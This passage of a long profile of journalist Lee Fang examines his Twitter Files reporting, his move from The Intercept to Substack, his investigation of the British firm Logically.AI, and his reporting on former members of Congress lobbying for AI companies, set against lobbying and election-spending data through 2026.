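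Morschhaeuser said Germany's cybersecurity agency had also contacted her. After publication, the agency told The Intercept that it had issued an alert because it feared a "DDoS attack", in which a flood of traffic overwhelms a service. It said the campaign's politics had played no part. Neither the agency nor Twitter answered the council's questions.

In July 2023 the council reprimanded both BioNTech and Twitter for breaking the profession's transparency rules. It had information that Twitter had monitored the campaign closely and marked some posts as misleading or reduced their reach, but it could not establish that Twitter did so because of BioNTech's request. In *German Council Reprimands Vaccine Makers for Censorship Attempts Revealed in Twitter Files*, published that August, Fang (2023) reported the decision as confirmation of his story and again wrote that BioNTech had tried to suppress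 activists' tweets. He added that the House Judiciary Committee had cited his reporting in a request to Pfizer for documents.

The January article had a better-documented section on a campaign called Stronger, run by the nonprofit Public Good Projects. Stronger sent Twitter lists of posts and accounts to act on, and helped the company develop bots to detect vaccine misinformation. Fang used tax documents and other disclosures to show that all $1,275,000 of the campaign's funding came from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a lobbying group financed by companies including Pfizer and Moderna.

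Many of the tweets that Stronger flagged were plainly false, such as claims that vaccines contained microchips. Others were arguments about policy, such as the question of what a vaccine passport would achieve if vaccinated people could still spread the virus. Joe Smyser, who ran Public Good Projects, said the lobbying group had given the money with "no questions asked" and that he had only wanted to help people get vaccinated. He also confirmed that his organisation had never flagged anything the drug industry posted. An organisation funded by the industry was therefore checking only one side of the argument, though this doesn't prove that the industry directed the flagging.

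### An owner's archive

The main criticism of the Twitter Files was that Musk had an interest in the outcome. He had just replaced the people whose emails he was opening, and he decided who could read them. Renée DiResta, a Stanford researcher quoted in Techdirt, called the project a "missed opportunity" and said Musk was using "niche examples" to settle scores with Twitter's former leaders. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, wanted Musk to release everything at once so that many more people could interpret it.

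Taibbi replied to accusations that he was doing public relations for Musk by asking how many of his critics had run stories for anonymous sources at the FBI, the CIA or the Pentagon. He had a point about motives, since people who leak documents usually want something. But a reporter with an ordinary leak can look for a second source inside the organisation to supply what the first left out, whereas nobody could consult any of Twitter's archive without Musk's consent.

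The charge that the files served Musk's quarrels applies less to Fang than to the writers who covered Trump and the laptop. Fang chose what to ask for, and he asked about the military and about corporate lobbying, both of which he had covered for years. His Pentagon article embarrassed Twitter's former executives, but it also reported that whitelisted accounts were still running under Musk. Twitter did not respond to his questions about either story.

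The charge about control is harder to answer. Fang could corroborate individual emails, and the German council later confirmed the exchange with BioNTech. But he could not know what the attorney's searches had missed, so his evidence that Twitter gave the military special treatment is much stronger than any evidence of how unusual that treatment was. Techdirt listed questions he might have asked, such as how many accounts were on the whitelist and who could add one. Other reporters could not fill the gap by repeating his searches at Twitter, as they could check one of his early articles by requesting the same tax return.

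Techdirt also doubted Fang's understanding of the subject because of an Intercept article he had co-written shortly before about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that protects computer networks. The blog said the article misunderstood what the agency did and wrongly claimed that the government had demanded that the laptop story be suppressed. But Fang had the email behind the doubtful part of the BioNTech article and seems to have misread it, so that problem has little to do with expertise or with Musk's control.

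### Leaving The Intercept

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Fang posted an interview with a Black man who asked why a Black life mattered "only when a white man takes it". Akela Lacy, a Black colleague at The Intercept, accused Fang on Twitter of racism and of repeatedly pushing "black on black crime" narratives after colleagues had asked him to stop. Fang apologised for "insensitivity to the lived experience of others". Taibbi wrote in an essay excerpted by RealClearInvestigations (2020) that Fang had to apologise to save his career. Jonathan Chait, quoted in Reason's *The Revolution is Eating its Own*, argued that the man in the video wanted to add to the movement's demands, not replace them. The Objective's *How to erase Black journalists* countered that Fang should have explained how others had used the phrase to excuse racism. According to Current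 Affairs' *Has The American Left Lost Its Mind?* (2020), Lacy accepted the apology and said she had never wanted Fang fired, while Glenn Greenwald, a colleague who supported Fang, denied that anyone had forced him to apologise.

Fang stayed at The Intercept for almost three more years, until March 2023. The following month he announced that he would devote his time mainly to Substack, a platform for free and paid newsletters. Taibbi, who was already publishing there, welcomed him in a post that The Informer Post reproduced. He wrote that The Intercept should have built itself around Fang's kind of journalism, but that Fang's "tendency to hit in both directions" and keep his own point of view "seemed to complicate his stay there". This was a friend's impression, not Fang's own explanation, and Taibbi did not mention the 2020 dispute.

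Fang's first Substack article used unpublished material from the Twitter Files. In December 2023, when he republished the Pentagon investigation, he told subscribers that he still had many notes from his visits to Twitter's offices and planned to publish more from them soon.

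## Independent reporting and the AI lobby since 2023

Since moving to Substack, Fang has published mainly in his own newsletter, LeeFang.com. The newsletter directory Reletter lists it as twice-weekly, with a second author, Jack Poulson, who runs the research group Tech Inquiry. Poulson was a research scientist at Google until he resigned in 2018 over its plan for a censored search engine in China. UnHerd's *Lee Fang and Jack Poulson* describes Fang as a contributing editor at the British opinion site.

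Fang publishes some of his longer investigations jointly with RealClearInvestigations, an American news site. AI is one of many subjects he covers. His author page there lists 2025 articles about federal agencies' warnings before the Los Angeles fires, Jeffrey Epstein's purchase of a Caribbean island, and an online campaign linked to Israel that tried to recruit Iranians to overthrow their government.

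At ThinkProgress, Fang usually targeted conservative groups, but conservative sites now publish his work. The Daily Signal, founded by the Heritage Foundation, has run his articles on billionaires who fund progressive maths teaching and on lobbyists who oppose Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s healthy eating agenda. The Kennedy article resembles his early work on corporate lobbying, except that the lobbyists opposed an official in a Republican administration.

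### Logically and the monitoring of speech

Fang (2024) investigated a British company that sells AI software for finding misinformation on social media. RealClearInvestigations published the article, *Logically.AI and Censorship's Expanding Global Reach*, on 25 January, and it appeared on LeeFang.com the next day as *British AI Firm Helped Censor Activists and Journalists*.

Lyric Jain founded Logically in 2017, at 22, because he believed that lies had persuaded Britain to leave the European Union. The company says its software follows more than a million conversations. Logically reports its findings to clients, including governments, and also checks facts for Meta. When Logically rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and attached a warning.

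In January 2021 the British government gave Logically a £400,000 contract to monitor "potentially harmful disinformation online". Its contracts with two departments eventually totalled £2.5 million. Some of the people in its reports were simply critics of government policy. Logically recorded comments against vaccine passports by Silkie Carlo, head of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, and a tweet by Alexandre de Figueiredo, a London academic who had published research suggesting that such passports could reduce trust in vaccines. Big Brother Watch had uncovered these documents and the *Telegraph* had already reported on them, so this part of the article mostly brought British findings to American readers. Big Brother Watch's *Private Wires* (2024) later reported that the government unit behind the contracts was still monitoring "disinformation" under a new name.

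Logically's work in the United States was less well known. Fang obtained the company's proposal to monitor posts about the 2022 midterm elections for the state of Oregon. It offered "unlimited takedown attempts" and said the company would also act against "malinformation", meaning accurate information that feeds a harmful narrative. A separate confidential proposal described a pilot in which the Chicago police would use AI to analyse local rap music and predict violence. Pentagon records showed that Logically was a subcontractor on a Special Operations Command programme. It also worked with ThunderCat, a company that helps technology firms compete for government contracts. Fang compared this arrangement with how Google had kept its name off the Maven contract.

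Oregon's Secretary of State said the office had "no authority, ability, or desire to censor speech". State Representative Ed Diehl, who had given Fang the contract, replied that the proposal offered the office a way to flag content for removal. Logically and Meta did not answer Fang's questions, though Logically had previously said that it did not give Facebook the evidence it collected for the British government.

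Fang showed convincingly that a government contractor had classified lawful criticism as "disinformation". His headline claim that Logically "helped censor" people needs more evidence, because a report to a ministry doesn't show that anything was removed, and a sales proposal only describes what a company would like to do. His BioNTech story a year earlier had a similar problem. In an article about fact-checkers who overstate what they know, he also overstated the evidence on the origin of Covid-19, writing that a "preponderance of evidence" pointed to a laboratory leak, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute.

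Logically said in a corporate disclosure that it was experimenting with language models that would generate "counter speech". Fang described these as bots that would dispute posts in real time, but he did not report that any were in use.

### Former members of Congress with AI clients

In August 2025, Fang returned to lobbying disclosures in *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*, this time for the AI industry. He counted more than 500 entities lobbying on AI in the latest filings, probably those for April to June. They wanted to influence government contracts, data centre policy, and federal preemption, where a national law or rule overrides state and local ones.

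Fang then named nine former members of Congress, beginning with Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona who had become a senior adviser at the law and lobbying firm Hogan Lovells. In a promotional video for the firm, Sinema said she was excited to start working with companies and singled out those in AI. Fang also named Laphonza Butler, a former senator from California who was a consultant to OpenAI.

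The other seven had registered as lobbyists:

- Richard Burr, a former Republican senator, represented Lazarus AI, which sells AI products to the Defense Department.
- Cheri Bustos, formerly a senior House Democrat, represented OpenAI through the firm Mercury.
- Kevin Yoder represented Microsoft and BigBear.ai.
- William Lacy Clay represented Windward, a maritime AI company.
- Chris Stewart represented Polygraf AI and Virtualitics.
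- Jeff Miller represented Palantir.
- Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, had represented OpenAI and now worked for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google.

Federal law probably explains why Sinema and Butler were advisers. A former senator may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and a former House member may not do so for one year. The ban covers contacts meant to influence members or their staff on a client's behalf. Former members may still join a lobbying firm immediately, plan a client's strategy and, in most cases, approach executive agencies. Butler left the Senate in December 2024 and Sinema in January 2025, so both were still within their two years when Fang wrote. The waiting periods for all seven registered lobbyists had ended, though Burr's had ended only that January.

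Many advisers never have to register, because the law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. The defence company TurbineOne uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for its AI messaging, but the firm is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees do not appear in any disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Sinema has since become co-chair of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil. The coalition had not yet appeared in lobbying disclosures when Tanglis and O'Grady wrote *Generative Influence* (2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Fang was right to include people who had not registered, although his headline calls them all lobbyists.

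The Bustos example shows the limits of lobbying disclosures. OpenAI hired Mercury, which registered Bustos as a lobbyist for OpenAI, and the disclosure gives the subject as "issues related to artificial intelligence policy". This establishes that OpenAI was paying for the help of someone who knew the House Democrats well. It does not identify a bill or show whether OpenAI wanted stricter or weaker rules. To show that OpenAI was writing the law, Fang would have needed evidence that a member of Congress had adopted a provision at Bustos's request. He had used internal emails to trace requests of this kind at Twitter, but he had no such emails in this case.

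Some of the other examples have less to do with writing AI laws. Yoder's filing for BigBear.ai mentions policies affecting AI products for "defense, national security, travel & transportation", which could mean government sales as much as regulation. Coleman worked on a campaign against an antitrust bill, and its link to AI was the argument that breaking up technology companies would harm American AI.

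The article also does not support the word "increasingly" in its headline, because Fang named nine people from one year and did not say how many former members had AI clients in earlier years. He gave no source for his statement that AI firms were hiring "hundreds of former government officials", and he quoted no reply from any of the nine or their clients. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later gave Bloomberg Government the company's general view that AI will affect everyone and so "everyone should care about AI policy".

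### Measuring the AI lobby

Fang's figure of 500 is smaller than Public Citizen's count of more than 3,500 AI lobbyists because he counted organisations rather than people. The figures below all come from federal lobbying disclosures.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | Entities lobbying on AI | Latest filings in August 2025 | Over 500 |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Clients lobbying on AI | All of 2025 | 1,024 |
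| Tanglis and O'Grady | Individual lobbyists | All of 2025 | 3,570 |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Pairings of a lobbyist with a client | All of 2025 | 6,110 |
| Bloomberg Government | Fees to outside lobbying firms | All of 2025 | Almost $130 million |

The closest match to Fang's number is Tanglis and O'Grady's count of 1,024 clients, which is about twice as large, partly because it includes every client that reported AI lobbying at any point in the year. They also searched for data centres and autonomous vehicles, while Fang did not explain what he had searched for. Their count for 2022 was 304, so the growth he described is real.

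None of these figures measures effort devoted to AI alone. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in 2025 counts as an AI lobbyist, even if they spent the rest of the year on taxes. Lobbying firms do not have to divide their income by issue, so Bloomberg Government's total includes some money for other work. It also omits the companies' own lobbying departments, which makes it too low in that respect. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that their search missed filings that used vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres.

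Fang also conflated entities that lobby on AI with "AI firms". Only 200 of the 1,024 clients that Public Citizen counted were software and services companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, the subject of Fang's 2010 report, used the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Some clients were lobbying against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright better protected from them, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the songwriters' group ASCAP paid more than Anthropic did.

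Still, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the pairings in Public Citizen's data. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

Spending rose again in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, Google $3.57 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. These totals cover each company's federal lobbying on all subjects.

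Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That exceeds all the fees in Bloomberg Government's total for 2025. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums for campaigning but must name its donors, so its funding is dark money only if a donor is itself a group that conceals its funders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among Leading the Future's largest backers. They also gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. A reporter would not find any of these contributions in lobbying disclosures.

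### Are AI companies writing the rules?

Fang ended his August 2025 article by asking how Americans would cope as automation replaced workers "en masse" in fields as different as trucking and copyediting, though he added that the pace and scale were "yet to be seen". He was more certain about the politics, writing that the companies that stood to gain most were "taking control of the policymaking apparatus" to write the laws for the transition. He did not propose any rules of his own or discuss whether advanced AI might escape human control.

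Federal preemption is a good test of his claim, because large AI companies wanted it and the results are public. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried to use a provision in a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, six weeks before Fang's article. The article mentions lobbying on preemption but not the vote. The companies would not have lost so badly if they controlled Congress.

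They did better with the White House. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Lind (2025), a columnist at UnHerd, had written a few weeks earlier that Congress was unlikely to pass preemption and that many Republican state officials would resist any attempt to impose it indirectly.

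New York's governor soon tested the order by signing the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act, cited the signing in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* as proof that he could stand up to the industry. Bores was running for Congress and had reason to present it as a victory. The companies also gained, because the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the bill the legislature passed to $1 million in the final law.

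The best evidence for Fang's view is Congress's inaction on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady argue that lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation. According to a count that POGO cites, members had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current Congress by October 2026, and about half aimed to reduce harms. Lobbyists usually find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, so the companies may have considerable power even if no law reflects it. But Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, and counting lobbyists doesn't show how much of the inaction is due to them rather than to ordinary deadlock. The companies also disagree about regulation, and some want more oversight.

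Access to officials has not protected individual companies either. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department. That summer the department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline while it negotiated. The government also delayed OpenAI's newest model during a quarter in which the company spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter.

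The industry's most expensive defeats have been outside Washington. Opponents blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth an estimated $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures cited in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres, but the governor vetoed it, and New York's legislature sent its own to the governor, according to an article reproduced by the Economic Security Project. Fang had looked only at federal filings, which do not cover lobbying of state legislatures or local planning boards.
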